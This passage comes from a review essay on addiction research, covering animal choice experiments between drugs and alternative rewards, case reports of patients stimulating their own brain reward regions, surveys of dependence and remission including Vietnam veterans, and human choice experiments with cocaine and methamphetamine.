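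The rats that gave up methamphetamine for company also craved it less later. In rats that had lost access to the drug, presses on the drug lever in a half-hour test rose from roughly 20 on the first day of abstinence to more than 35 on the fifteenth, while in rats that had chosen company they stayed at about 20. NIDA reports that two brain regions linked to relapse were also less active in the rats that had chosen company. This is probably the study's most interesting result, because it suggests that how an animal stops taking a drug affects how strongly it craves the drug afterwards.

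Later work supports the main finding. *What does a dollar mean to you?*, a 2025 paper on rewarding people for abstinence, describes a 2021 experiment by Venniro's group in which every rat chose company over cocaine every time, unless the company was delayed or paired with punishment. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, from 2026, extends the idea to relapse after cocaine or heroin. The experimenters identified cells that had been active while a rat was with young rats, and found that rats would stimulate themselves to reactivate those cells. Normal social contact apparently activates some of the same reward circuitry that the electrode stimulates directly.

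*Friend of the Devil*, a review of harmful social influences on drug use, cites experiments in which rats living in groups took less cocaine if their cagemates had never had any.

### Time for the drug to wear off

The most serious objection to all these choice experiments is that they space the choices further apart than people on a binge do. Lenoir and colleagues' rats chose every ten minutes, but the usual dose of cocaine acts for about four, so each choice came after the last dose had worn off.

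Stocco, Purpura and colleagues (2025) tested this with methamphetamine and food pellets in *Time to choose*. Rats of both sexes took the drug far more often when choices were 20 seconds apart than when they were ten minutes apart. Most earlier methamphetamine studies, including those from Venniro's group, had used the ten-minute gap. So the near-total preference for company may hold only for rats that are sober, or at least less intoxicated, when they choose.

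Ahmed's group had partly anticipated the objection in 2007 by letting ten rats take cocaine freely for an hour just before choosing. Those rats also switched to sweet water, often abruptly. But their choices were still ten minutes apart, so the cocaine had time to wear off during the session, and the result doesn't show what they would have done with 20-second gaps.

Stocco and colleagues also measured how many presses rats would make for each reward when it was the only one available. In the experiment that compared the two gaps, rats, especially females, worked harder for methamphetamine than for food. In an earlier experiment, this measure was only loosely correlated with the rats' choices between the two (r = 0.40). How hard an animal will work for a drug alone, which most of the research in the previous sections measured, is therefore a poor guide to what it will give up to get the drug.

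Rats can switch from one reward to another within a single session as the first becomes harder to get. In *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations*, Nowak, Estes and colleagues (2025) kept cocaine at three presses while raising the number of presses needed for a sugar pellet from 1 to 50. Rats mostly took sugar early on and cocaine later, and the dose of cocaine affected the balance between the two. The experimenters then kept the rats off food for a day, disconnected the cocaine or added a blast of unpleasant noise to each infusion. Males shifted towards sugar after each of these changes but females did not, although the two sexes had behaved alike until then. If this holds up, a good alternative may keep some animals off a drug but fail to draw others away once they have settled on it.

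### Where the alternative loses

Rats seem less willing to give up heroin than cocaine for another reward. In 2013 Ahmed's group reported that rats with long daily access to heroin came to choose it over sweet water more often than before. Theories of addiction predict this change, but long access to cocaine had not produced it. Yet Venniro and colleagues' rats gave up heroin for company as readily as they gave up methamphetamine. The alternative reward may explain the difference, but no experiment here compares both drugs with both alternatives.

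The results from monkeys are harder to explain. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that Aigner and Balster's monkeys ignored the food because it wasn't sweet enough, and other experiments with monkeys show that a larger food reward makes a given dose of cocaine less attractive. But Lenoir and colleagues also cite a study in which every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a sugar pellet, and they accept that primates may be more susceptible to cocaine than rats. The gap between choices can't explain Aigner and Balster's 1978 result, since their monkeys had 15 minutes between choices. However, those monkeys could get the drug day and night, which no rat in the choice experiments could.

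*Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, a 2019 review, concludes that the vast majority of animals turn away from drugs once they have broader choices. This is about right for rats that can get a good alternative immediately and with little effort, and that have time to sober up between choices. For cocaine, it holds even after weeks of heavy use. But it is too strong as a general rule, because many of the same rats can return to the drug when the alternative takes more effort or arrives later, or when there is less time between choices. Routtenberg and Lindy's rats starved while pressing a lever for brain stimulation, which shows that animals can choose a strong enough direct reward even over food they need to survive.

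## Case reports of patients with electrodes in reward regions

Since the 1950s, doctors have treated illness by implanting electrodes in human brain regions similar to those that rats stimulate in themselves, and have sometimes let patients operate the switch.

### Robert Heath's programme at Tulane

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, treated the earliest of these patients. Baumeister (2000), in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, dates the programme from 1950, three years before Olds's misplaced electrode, and counts about 100 patients over three decades. Heath's team first tried to treat schizophrenia, then other conditions. Most of the patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality*. The team drilled through their skulls to implant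 the electrodes and left them in, at first for days and later for years. Heath was most interested in the septal region, a name he used for a broad area deep in the forebrain that included the nucleus accumbens.

The treatment worked poorly, and early complications such as infections and seizures were common, according to the review *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*. Even so, accounts of the programme were admiring for almost twenty years.

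In 1963 Bishop, Elder and Heath described a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia who had electrodes in eight brain structures, including the septal region, the amygdala and the caudate nucleus. He had a lever and a button that each switched on one electrode. As in earlier animal experiments, the experimenters kept changing the current settings and which electrodes he controlled, and these changes clearly influenced his behavior. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"*, point out that Bishop and his colleagues never stated that the man consented to the experiment or understood its purpose.

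Heath's paper from the same year, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, covers two patients and concludes that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. The case of a man with narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden attacks of sleep, suggests what those reasons might be. The brain-stimulation researcher José Delgado recounts in *Toward a Psychocivilized Society* that the man carried a small stimulator that counted his presses for 17 weeks. He pressed the septal button most. It made him feel "good", as if he were approaching an orgasm, but he could never reach it and often felt impatient and anxious. Pressing also greatly relieved his narcolepsy. He may have been pressing for the feeling, to try to reach orgasm or to stay awake, and the number of presses isn't enough to determine which.

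### Patient B-19

Heath's most famous patient was a 24-year-old gay man known as B-19, who had epilepsy and had repeatedly been in hospital with suicidal depression. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) report using brain stimulation to try to change his sexual orientation.

The experiment was unethical from the start. Being gay is not an illness, so there was nothing to treat. B-19 was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, which left him poorly placed to refuse. Heath later stimulated his brain while he had sex with a prostitute whom Heath had paid $50. Nor was B-19 the only person Heath wronged. Heath also tested LSD and another drug, bulbocapnine, on Black prisoners who did not know what they were being given, as proto.life's *The shocking thing about the brain* (2018) reports.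 (There are also allegations of CIA involvement, but Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* could find no reliable source for CIA funding.)

For limited periods, B-19 had a device that let him stimulate several sites in his own brain. He soon concentrated on the septal region, which he stimulated 1,200 times in one three-hour session and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. He protested each time the experimenters took the device away. His rate in the three-hour session, about 400 presses an hour, was well below the roughly 1,000 an hour that Olds recorded from a rat with a septal electrode, but it was still very high for a person who could have done other things.

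These counts are the most trustworthy part of the case. Heath also claimed that B-19 became interested in women and had a ten-month affair with one, but Scientific American notes that a later review casts doubt on whether the change lasted. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and reading what he wanted into the data. The claim that B-19 felt pleasure also comes from Heath, who had strong reasons to want the experiment to succeed.

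### A dial for chronic pain

The human case closest to the fictional wirehead began as an ordinary attempt to relieve pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in the right side of her thalamus, at a point that relays sensations from the body. She could adjust the strength of the current herself with a dial.

Soon after the operation she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. They were strongest when she left the device at 75 per cent of its maximum and added short bursts at full power, though the bursts never brought her to orgasm. At worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get more current. She carried on despite several episodes of abnormally fast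 heartbeat. Over the last two years covered by the report, she also had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, at times drank compulsively and did almost nothing else.

At times the patient begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. She evidently had a goal that conflicted with stimulation, though she could act on that goal only briefly. Her pleas are hard to explain if she simply preferred stimulation to everything else in her life.

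Portenoy and colleagues tested how the stimulation affected her. During stimulation, the left side of her body became weak and lost sensation, her pupils widened and her stress hormones rose. Her verbal abilities got worse, but her visual and spatial processing improved. The researchers concluded that a person can become addicted to deep brain stimulation (treatment with implanted electrodes). Her behaviour also fits the definition of addiction used here, since she kept stimulating herself despite serious harm and found it very hard to stop.

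Pain relief doesn't seem to explain why she kept using the electrode. According to *The Erotic Button*, a blog post by chemicalmind that adds much of her history, the electrode controlled her pain for only a few months, and she used it more after the pain came back. The post also says that she had abused alcohol, which may have made her more vulnerable. The post is not fully reliable, since it puts the electrode on the wrong side of her brain.

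The electrode was in a part of the thalamus that does not belong to the dopamine circuit described earlier. It is unclear from the case report whether the current reached that circuit indirectly or the erotic sensations were enough to keep her stimulating herself. Either way, placing an electrode outside the well-known reward regions does not guarantee that a patient will avoid compulsive self-stimulation.

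### Wanting without much pleasure

Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach doubt that most of these electrodes gave much pleasure. In *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2008), they point out that Heath never quotes B-19 as saying that the current felt nice. The current made him want sex more rather than replacing it, just as it made him want to press the button more. Portenoy's patient described erotic sensations mixed with anxiety, along with extreme thirst and waves of heat and cold.

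In their interpretation, these patients may have felt wanting without liking, directed mainly at the button and at pressing it. Someone in this state might say that life suddenly seemed more compelling, and an observer could easily mistake that for pleasure. Chemicalmind quotes Berridge as saying that nobody would sign up for such an electrode based on the description given by the woman with the dial.

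This explanation fits her case well but is less convincing for B-19. Heath wrote that B-19 reported feelings of pleasure, warmth and alertness, and the lack of a quotation is weak evidence that he didn't feel them. Berridge and Kringelbach also mention that neither patient had an orgasm, but this doesn't show much either, because most pleasures don't end in one. They accept that some electrodes may cause real pleasure.

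Delgado and two colleagues stimulated the caudate nucleus of a man with epilepsy who was normally reserved and worried about his illness. Within 30 seconds he was talking more than twice as much as before, and he then joked and sang loudly, tapping along with his hand. The apparent euphoria lasted about ten minutes. It returned in three separate sessions, which makes coincidence an unlikely explanation, and stimulating other areas did not produce it. Koivuniemi and Otto criticise the team for repeating the stimulation with no record that he had agreed to it.

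### The man who found 5 volts too much

The best evidence for pleasure comes from a patient who rated his feelings as his doctor changed the current. He was a 33-year-old German with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, and electrodes in his nucleus accumbens had already helped with both. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to score his well-being and his anxiety on a scale of 1 to 10. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* gives the results:

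| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | near normal | near normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts he smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. At 5 volts the ecstasy was almost out of control and his anxiety came back. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a "little happier" over the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, and the man accepted this. Eventually he stopped coming to his check-ups, and his doctors lost track of him.

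The scores might partly reflect relief, since up to 4 volts his well-being rose as his anxiety fell. The voltage also rose in steps, so he may have come to expect each setting to feel better than the last. But it is hard to describe his response to 4 volts as wanting without liking. His request the next day was also quite unlike the behaviour of Portenoy's patient. He asked for a moderate increase and gave a reason, while the device was at a setting that made him feel roughly normal. A person who remembered a pleasant experience and planned to have more of it would do the same.

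Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins discussed the case in 2012. They saw nothing inherently wrong with raising a person's mood in this way, but argued that there was too little evidence of benefit to justify the risk and expense. They also argued that a patient's request does not oblige doctors to go beyond a therapeutic setting.

*Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* (Schermer, 2011) retells a case from a newspaper interview. The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys was treating a young woman for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and one stimulation setting made her very happy without reducing her symptoms. She asked him to keep that setting because she finally felt well. He told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and switched the device off.

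Relief from the disorder can't explain her happiness, since her symptoms remained. Schermer doubts that she was better off, because feeling good is not the same as having a life that goes well, and because the current may have influenced her request to continue it. The second concern applies to many requests from people already receiving direct reward, including the one in Tübingen, but it doesn't show that her happiness was false. The interview includes no measurements, so her case adds less than his to what is known about pleasure.

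### The same region, with no euphoria

Three patients in Germany had a very different experience of current in the nucleus accumbens. Schlaepfer, Cohen and colleagues, in *Deep Brain Stimulation to Reward Circuitry Alleviates Anhedonia in Refractory Major Depression*, treated people whose severe depression had resisted drugs, psychotherapy and electroconvulsive therapy. On a questionnaire that measures drug-like euphoria from 0 to 16, all three scored 0 whether the current was on or off, and none of them could tell which it was. Yet in the blinded part of the trial, their average depression score was 24.7 after a week with the current on and 29.3 after a week with it off. (Before treatment it was 33.7.)

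The stimulation did seem to change what the patients wanted. One man noticed no effect after a minute of stimulation, but said he was in Cologne, had never seen its cathedral and planned to visit it. He went the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had last enjoyed 12 years earlier.

These remarks fit well with Berridge and Kringelbach's view that stimulation can increase wanting without giving pleasure. But the woman added that bowling would be "quite pleasurable", so she expected to like what she wanted. Neither patient asked for more current, and both wanted things in the outside world, whereas a wirehead would have come to want only the device.

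It's unclear why 4 volts made the man in Tübingen ecstatic when Schlaepfer and colleagues' three patients felt nothing at up to 4 or 5 volts. The electrodes may have been in slightly different places. The three patients also had an illness whose main symptoms include an inability to feel pleasure, which might have blunted any euphoria. There were too few patients to tell which of these mattered.

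### Treatment, and how often things go wrong

Doctors have since stimulated other parts of the reward system in people with depression. The medial forebrain bundle is a particularly interesting target because rats work very hard to receive current there. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen, 2017) lists the small trials published by then. The table shows the trials that targeted reward regions. Responders are patients whose depression improved substantially, usually by at least half on a rating scale.

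| Target | Patients treated | Responders | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens | 3 | 1 | 6 to 23 weeks |
| Nucleus accumbens | 10 | 5 | 12 months |
| Ventral striatum and nearby fibres | 15 | 3 | within 16 weeks |
| Medial forebrain bundle | 7 | 6 | up to 6 months |
| Medial forebrain bundle | 4 | 2 of 3 assessed | 26 weeks |

The result of 6 out of 7 is striking, but Schlaepfer led that trial, co-wrote the review, and has received funding from a company that makes the devices. The larger ventral striatum study had much worse results than people had hoped for after earlier trials.

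Researchers disagree about whether such patients will end up like the rats. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who treats depression by stimulating a different region, told Nautilus that stimulating the reward system will produce people who demand more and more current. Schlaepfer replied that patients with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle had never become manic, and that too much current gave them at worst a tingling feeling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. This is reassuring about safety, but it doesn't answer Mayberg unless the patients could turn up the current themselves, because a rat without a lever wouldn't become compulsive either. In the accumbens trial, at least, patients could not control the current.

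Stimulating a reward region appears to have weakened one man's addiction. His doctors put electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat an anxiety disorder. His anxiety didn't improve, but his alcohol dependence went into remission, and his doctors proposed the accumbens as a target for treating addiction. This single case is a reason to run a trial, but the stimulation may not have caused his recovery, because people sometimes stop drinking without it.

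Many more patients have electrodes for Parkinson's disease, which doctors often treat by stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure involved in movement. According to Mind Hacks, doctors reported in 2005 on a man who grew fond of the "morphine like" sensation he got from switching his stimulator on and off. *Self-stimulatory behavior associated with deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Morgan et al., 2006) also describes self-stimulation in patients treated this way. About 4 per cent of patients with electrodes at this site develop hypomania, a state of unusually high mood and energy, but that figure doesn't measure how many would stimulate themselves compulsively.

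By the time Schermer wrote, more than 35,000 people had received electrodes for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, so the few published cases of compulsive self-stimulation suggest that it is rare. But we can't estimate a rate from them, because most of these electrodes were not aimed at reward regions, some patients can't adjust their own current, and doctors don't write up every case they see. The reports do show that it can happen, and Portenoy's patient is a counterexample to the claim that a person would always have the sense to stop.

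Even when a patient's behaviour changes dramatically, the electrode may not be the cause. Beeker and colleagues describe a 63-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who began gambling within a month of starting stimulation, though his family said he had been a miser all his life. He ran up debts and sold his house, his wife wanted a divorce, and he attempted suicide three times. The gambling stopped after his doctors took him off one of his medicines, pergolide, which imitates dopamine, and left the stimulator running.

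## Population surveys of drug use, addiction and recovery

Far more people have tried drugs than have had electrodes implanted in their brains, so surveys can estimate how often drug use leads to addiction.

### From first use to addiction

*Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994) reports on interviews with 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54. Anyone who had taken a drug even once without medical direction counted as a user. Users counted as dependent, the psychiatric term for addicted, if they had shown at least three of nine signs for a month or repeatedly over a longer time. The signs include withdrawal symptoms, failed attempts to cut down and continued use despite known harm.

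*Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero, 2011) analysed a survey of about 43,000 people from 2001 and 2002. The survey counted people as dependent if they had at least three of seven signs. The last two columns give the paper's results as quoted by the reference site Drug Policy Facts.

| Drug | Anthony and colleagues: ever tried it | Anthony and colleagues: users ever dependent | Lopez-Quintero: dependent within 10 years of first use | Lopez-Quintero: dependent at some time in life |
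|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 75.6% | 31.9% | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Alcohol | 91.5% | 15.4% | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cannabis | 46.3% | 9.1% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
| Cocaine | 16.2% | 16.7% | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Heroin | 1.5% | 23.1% | not studied | not studied |

The two studies measured different things. Anthony and colleagues give lifetime prevalence among users, the share who had been dependent at any time up to the interview. A 19-year-old who started drinking last year and becomes dependent only after the interview is counted as not dependent. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues give cumulative probability, the estimated share of users who become dependent within a given number of years of first use. If 2 per cent of the users who are not yet dependent become so each year, the cumulative probability is 18 per cent after 10 years and 55 per cent after 40.

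A survey includes some users who started recently and others who started decades ago, so the lifetime prevalence should fall between the ten-year and lifetime probabilities. It does for every drug that both studies cover except cannabis, where it is slightly higher than both. The gap between the two probabilities is widest for tobacco because dependence on it develops slowly. According to Drogriporter, half of the eventual cases took up to 27 years to appear, compared with 13 for alcohol, 5 for cannabis and 4 for cocaine. The lifetime figure for tobacco depends heavily on people who started smoking long ago and may not hold for those starting now.

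The heroin figure is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 12 to 34 per cent, and it includes people who tried heroin only once or twice. In an earlier survey that Anthony and colleagues cite, 44 per cent of people who had used heroin more than five times met the criteria for abuse or dependence. That is a high risk, but more than half did not meet the criteria for either.

The US agency SAMHSA (2026) reports that 15.3 per cent of people aged 12 or over had a substance use disorder in the past year, down from 16.7 per cent in 2021. The figure comes from its latest national survey, which covered more than 60,000 people in 2025. Substance use disorder is a broader diagnosis than dependence. About 129 million people had drunk alcohol in the past month and 26 million had an alcohol use disorder in the past year, so at most about a fifth of people who drank that year had the disorder.

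### Heroin in Vietnam and after

In 1971 two US congressmen returned from Vietnam saying that 10 to 15 per cent of American servicemen were addicted to heroin. The government began testing soldiers' urine for opiates before they went home, and those who tested positive had to go through detoxification, which delayed their return by two weeks. It also commissioned Lee Robins, who had studied drug use in young Americans, to find out what happened to the men afterwards.

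Hall and Weier (2016), in *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*, describe how Robins's team took a random sample of 450 enlisted men who came home in September 1971, and another 450 who had tested positive that month. The team interviewed 95 per cent of the men eight to twelve months after their return and obtained urine from 92 per cent. The urine tests generally agreed with what the men said.

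In the random sample, 34 per cent had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20 per cent had used it heavily enough to have withdrawal symptoms for two days or more. After coming home, 10 per cent used heroin at least once. Just under 1 per cent of all the veterans became addicted again, or about 5 per cent of those who had been addicted in Vietnam. *Quitting Drugs* (Heyman, 2013) puts remission among the addicted men at 95 per cent after one year, 88 per cent after three and 96 per cent after 24. Many people disbelieved Robins because more than 90 per cent of heroin addicts treated in the United States relapsed within a year.

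Heroin in Vietnam was about 90 per cent pure and cost about $6 a day, so the men could afford to smoke it. At home a $20 bag was 10 per cent pure, which made injecting the efficient way to take it, and few of them had injected in Vietnam. Most said they could easily get heroin where they lived, but they stayed off it because they feared addiction, illness and arrest, and because their families and friends strongly disapproved.

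The veterans went on using cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates at about the same rates as in Vietnam. Three years after their return, more than a third had a serious alcohol problem, and men who had used heroin were especially likely to have one. Some of them had drunk heavily before the war and seem to have gone back to it. Robins, Helzer and colleagues (1998), in *Vietnam Veterans Three Years After Vietnam*, asked whether heroin is so much more pleasurable than other drugs that it displaces them. In Vietnam, heroin users did tend to drink little, but they used other illicit drugs heavily.

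The study is the nearest human counterpart to Rat Park, with far more subjects but less control. It is strong evidence that a change of setting can accompany lasting recovery from heroin addiction. It doesn't show which part of the setting mattered, because the price and purity of the heroin, the boredom, the danger and the people around them all changed at once when the soldiers went home. It also provides little evidence about people who have injected heroin for ten years, since most of the soldiers who used heroin did so less than daily and for less than a year.

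### How many stop, and how fast

Surveys usually estimate remission from two figures, the share of people who have ever been dependent and the share who were dependent in the past year:

$$\text{remission} = \frac{\text{ever dependent} - \text{dependent in past year}}{\text{ever dependent}}$$

Heyman calculated remission rates of 76, 83 and 81 per cent from three large US surveys of illicit drug dependence. A survey from the early 1980s gave only 57 per cent, but it counted former users as remitted only if they had no symptoms, while the later surveys allowed up to two. It also included people who had abused drugs without being dependent.

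Remission in this sense often doesn't mean abstinence. *Recovery From DSM–IV Alcohol Dependence* gives figures for American adults whose alcohol dependence began more than a year before a 1992 survey. Of these adults, 28 per cent still had a diagnosis, 22 per cent no longer drank, and 50 per cent drank without meeting the criteria, though some drank heavily.

Lopez-Quintero's group published a second paper in 2011, on remission, and Heyman fitted a curve to its data. If a constant fraction of those still dependent stop each year, the share who have stopped after $t$ years is

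$$R(t) = A(1 - e^{-rt})$$

where $A$ is the share who will ever stop and $r$ sets the pace. For cocaine, $A$ is 0.98 and $r$ is 0.17, so about 16 per cent of the remaining users stop each year. The formula gives 80 per cent after ten years, and the observed figure was 79. Half of the people dependent on cocaine had stopped by year 4. The same point came at year 6 for cannabis, year 16 for alcohol and about year 30 for cigarettes. (Someone who stopped using cocaine might still be dependent on another drug.)

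This is nearly the reverse of what the size of the dopamine surge would suggest. Cocaine causes a much larger surge than nicotine, yet people stay dependent on cigarettes more than seven times as long. Cigarettes are legal and sold everywhere, and their worst harms take decades to appear. These factors probably affect how long people stay dependent more than the size of the surge does.

The constant rate of quitting also fits poorly with Redish's model, in which every dose makes the drug harder to give up. Heyman also concludes from the constant rate that people who recover quickly and people who use for decades do not have two different disorders. If they did, the easy cases would quit first and the yearly rate would fall. The argument is reasonable, but quitting might also get easier with age, which could hide such a fall. The yearly rates for cocaine and cannabis also become erratic in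 later years, because few dependent users are left to count.

Treatment does not seem to be the reason most people stop. In the 2001–02 survey, at most 16 per cent of those currently addicted were receiving any, counting religious counselling and self-help groups. *Prevalence, Pathways, and Predictors of Recovery from Drug and Alcohol Problems* (Kelly, Bergman and colleagues, 2017) surveyed about 25,000 American adults. More than 9 per cent said they had overcome a drug or alcohol problem, and almost half of these had done so without assistance, according to Massachusetts General Hospital's *New Study Finds Almost Half of Those Who Report Resolving a Problem* (2017). Respondents decided for themselves what counted as a problem, so some of those who reported overcoming one were probably never addicted. In Britain, *The UK National Recovery Survey* (Day, Manitsa and colleagues, 2024) found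 that 5 per cent of 2,061 people reported having resolved a drug or alcohol problem.

The 2025 US survey also relied on people's own judgement. Of the 30.6 million adults who thought they had ever had a drug or alcohol problem, 73 per cent considered themselves recovered or in recovery.

### The people surveys miss

Household surveys leave out prisoners and the dead, and both groups include many people who never stopped. Heyman cites an estimate by Wilson Compton and colleagues that counting people in jails and prisons would raise the number of drug-dependent Americans by about 25 per cent. Suppose a survey finds 100 people who have ever been addicted, 80 of whom have stopped, and misses another 25 who have not stopped. The true remission rate is then 80 out of 125, or 64 per cent. The table extends the calculation.

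| Cases missed for every 100 counted | Share of all cases missed | Remission if none of them stopped | Remission if half of them stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 25 | 20% | 64% | 74% |
| 33 | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| 100 | 50% | 40% | 65% |
| 300 | 75% | 20% | 58% |

For remission to be as low as 20 per cent, the survey would have to have missed three people, all still addicted, for every one it counted. Heyman points out that about one American adult in ten would then have been addicted to an illicit drug at some time, and that millions of current addicts would have gone unnoticed. This is a good reply if the missing people are alive, but a weaker one if they have died, because large numbers of dead addicts could be absent from the survey without having gone unnoticed.

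Deaths probably distort the figures for heroin more than for any other drug. Anthony and colleagues found 64 heroin users aged 35 to 44, and estimated that almost a third of users in that age group had been dependent. Among people aged 45 to 54 they found only 13 users, one of whom had been dependent, and they suspected that many others had died. Thirteen people are too few to confirm this, but someone who dies of an overdose at 25 never got free of the drug, even if the addiction was short, and a survey of survivors leaves that person out.

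Surveys can undercount recoveries if people forget past dependence, or overcount them if people conceal current use. Heyman's review finds that people are mostly truthful about drugs when they have nothing to fear from the answer. In a 1996 follow-up of the Vietnam veterans, 6 per cent reported using opiates in the previous 90 days, but hair tests found them in only 4.5 per cent. Hair tests detect only recent use, however, so they cannot confirm that somebody was dependent twenty years ago.

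Critics also say that people who recover so easily, including the soldiers, were never really addicted. Heyman rightly objects that this argument makes recovery impossible by definition. A stronger argument is that three symptoms are enough for a diagnosis and losing one of them is enough for remission, so a mild case can come and go with little change in behaviour. Reporting remission separately for people who started with three symptoms and people who started with seven would do much to settle the question.

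### Why clinics see something different

Doctors who treat addiction see relapse constantly. Of the men who were addicted when they left Vietnam, 6 per cent had been in treatment. Nearly 70 per cent of that group relapsed within a year, compared with less than 12 per cent of the rest. Treatment need not have caused the difference. People who seek help are typically the most severely affected, according to the Recovery Research Institute's *1 in 10 Americans report having resolved a significant substance use problem*, and they more often have other psychiatric disorders. People with longer addictions are also more likely to turn up at a clinic, since a person addicted for twenty years has ten times as long to do so as a person addicted for two.

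Heyman collected treatment studies that followed up with patients at least three times. Remission rates varied widely between studies, but even among these patients they generally rose from one follow-up to the next.

Because of fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than heroin, the older remission figures may overestimate how many users recover today. The surveys behind Heyman's curves date from 2003 or earlier, when a user had a better chance of living long enough to quit. SAMHSA estimates that 768,000 people, 0.3 per cent of those aged 12 or over, used illicitly made fentanyl in 2025, a share that has not changed since 2021. That share can stay steady despite a high death rate if new users replace those who die, and the survey doesn't cover people in institutions. The survey's 73 per cent recovery figure is recent, but it combines all drugs with alcohol and comes only from survivors, so it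 is weak evidence about recovery from fentanyl use.

### Who stays addicted

Most people who try a strongly rewarding drug do not become addicted for life. Except with tobacco, most users never become dependent, and most of those who become dependent on an illicit drug eventually stop. Surveys miss prisoners, but including a plausible number of them would not change these findings. For heroin and fentanyl, however, deaths leave real doubt about how large the majority who stop is.

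Lopez-Quintero found that people were more likely to become dependent if they had another psychiatric disorder, were already dependent on another drug, or belonged to an ethnic minority. Most of the veterans who became addicted again at home had used opiates or other illicit drugs before the war and injected heroin during it. Anthony and colleagues found that people who were out of work had about three times the odds of a history of drug dependence, though some of them may have lost their jobs because of addiction.

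How long dependence lasts also varies between groups. Half of white Americans who had been dependent on cocaine had stopped by year 3, compared with year 8 for Black Americans. Heyman estimates that about 5 per cent of people who become dependent on cocaine are still using it heavily well into their forties.

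## Choice experiments and treatment trials in people, and whether addiction is a disease

To find out what would make a particular drug user choose differently today, researchers offer users money and see whether they still take the drug. Surveys can't show this, although they can count the people who stop using a drug.

### A dose or five dollars

In the late 1990s Carl Hart, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, paid crack smokers to live on a hospital ward and gave them pharmaceutical-grade cocaine. *Alternative reinforcers differentially modify cocaine self-administration by humans* (Hart, 2000) reports on six of them. Each session began with a sample of that day's dose (0, 12, 25 or 50 milligrams) and that day's alternative, a $5 voucher for either money or merchandise. The smokers then chose between the two five times. They took cocaine more often when the dose was larger, and less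 often when the alternative was money instead of merchandise.

The participants were committed users who typically spent $100 to $500 a week on crack. In an extract from Hart's memoir, printed with WNYC's *Poverty, Race and Addiction* (2013), a street bookseller smokes one dose with obvious pleasure and about 15 minutes later turns down the next for $5. Nobody begged for more or became violent. But some of the smokers who took the money may only have been postponing their next dose, since money can buy crack after the study ends more easily than a merchandise voucher can.

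In *Comparison of intranasal methamphetamine and d-amphetamine self-administration by humans* (Kirkpatrick, Gunderson and colleagues, 2012), Hart's group ran a similar experiment with 13 men who used methamphetamine about nine days a month. The men snorted methamphetamine, the closely related stimulant d-amphetamine, or a placebo, and also received $5 or $20. The next day, each man had ten chances to earn a tenth of the same dose or a tenth of the same money by pressing a mouse button. The seven men in the $5 group chose the drug 41 per cent of the time, and the six in the $20 group chose it 17 per cent of the time. The two groups had rated the drugs' effects similarly, so lower enjoyment doesn't seem to explain why the $20 group chose the drug less often.

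Each time a man chose the same reward, he had to press more to earn it, from 50 presses for the first choice to 2,800 for the tenth. Choosing one reward all ten times took 11,550 presses, while choosing each five times took only 3,100. A man who didn't care which he got would therefore have split his choices evenly, and 41 per cent is fairly close to an even split. The men offered $20 worked much harder than they had to, because eight choices of money and two of the drug took 6,500 presses, more than twice as many as an even split.

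*The Rational Choices of Crack Addicts*, Tierney's newspaper report on Hart's work, says that every user of either drug took the cash at $20. The published figure of 17 per cent doesn't support this for methamphetamine. Only three of the 13 men met the criteria for dependence, so the experiment mostly tested regular users who were not addicted.

In a later experiment with cocaine, people's choices changed much less. Foltin, Haney and colleagues (2015), in *Development of translational preclinical models in substance abuse*, let nine cocaine smokers choose between 25 milligrams of cocaine and a game of chance for a bonus paid at the end of the study. Neither requiring up to 4,000 responses for a dose nor offering up to eight plays of the game made a significant difference, but doing both at once slightly reduced cocaine choices. Inexperience with the method is unlikely to explain the result,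 because Foltin had worked with Hart on the methamphetamine study. A gamble may have been a poor substitute for a guaranteed $5, and nine people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

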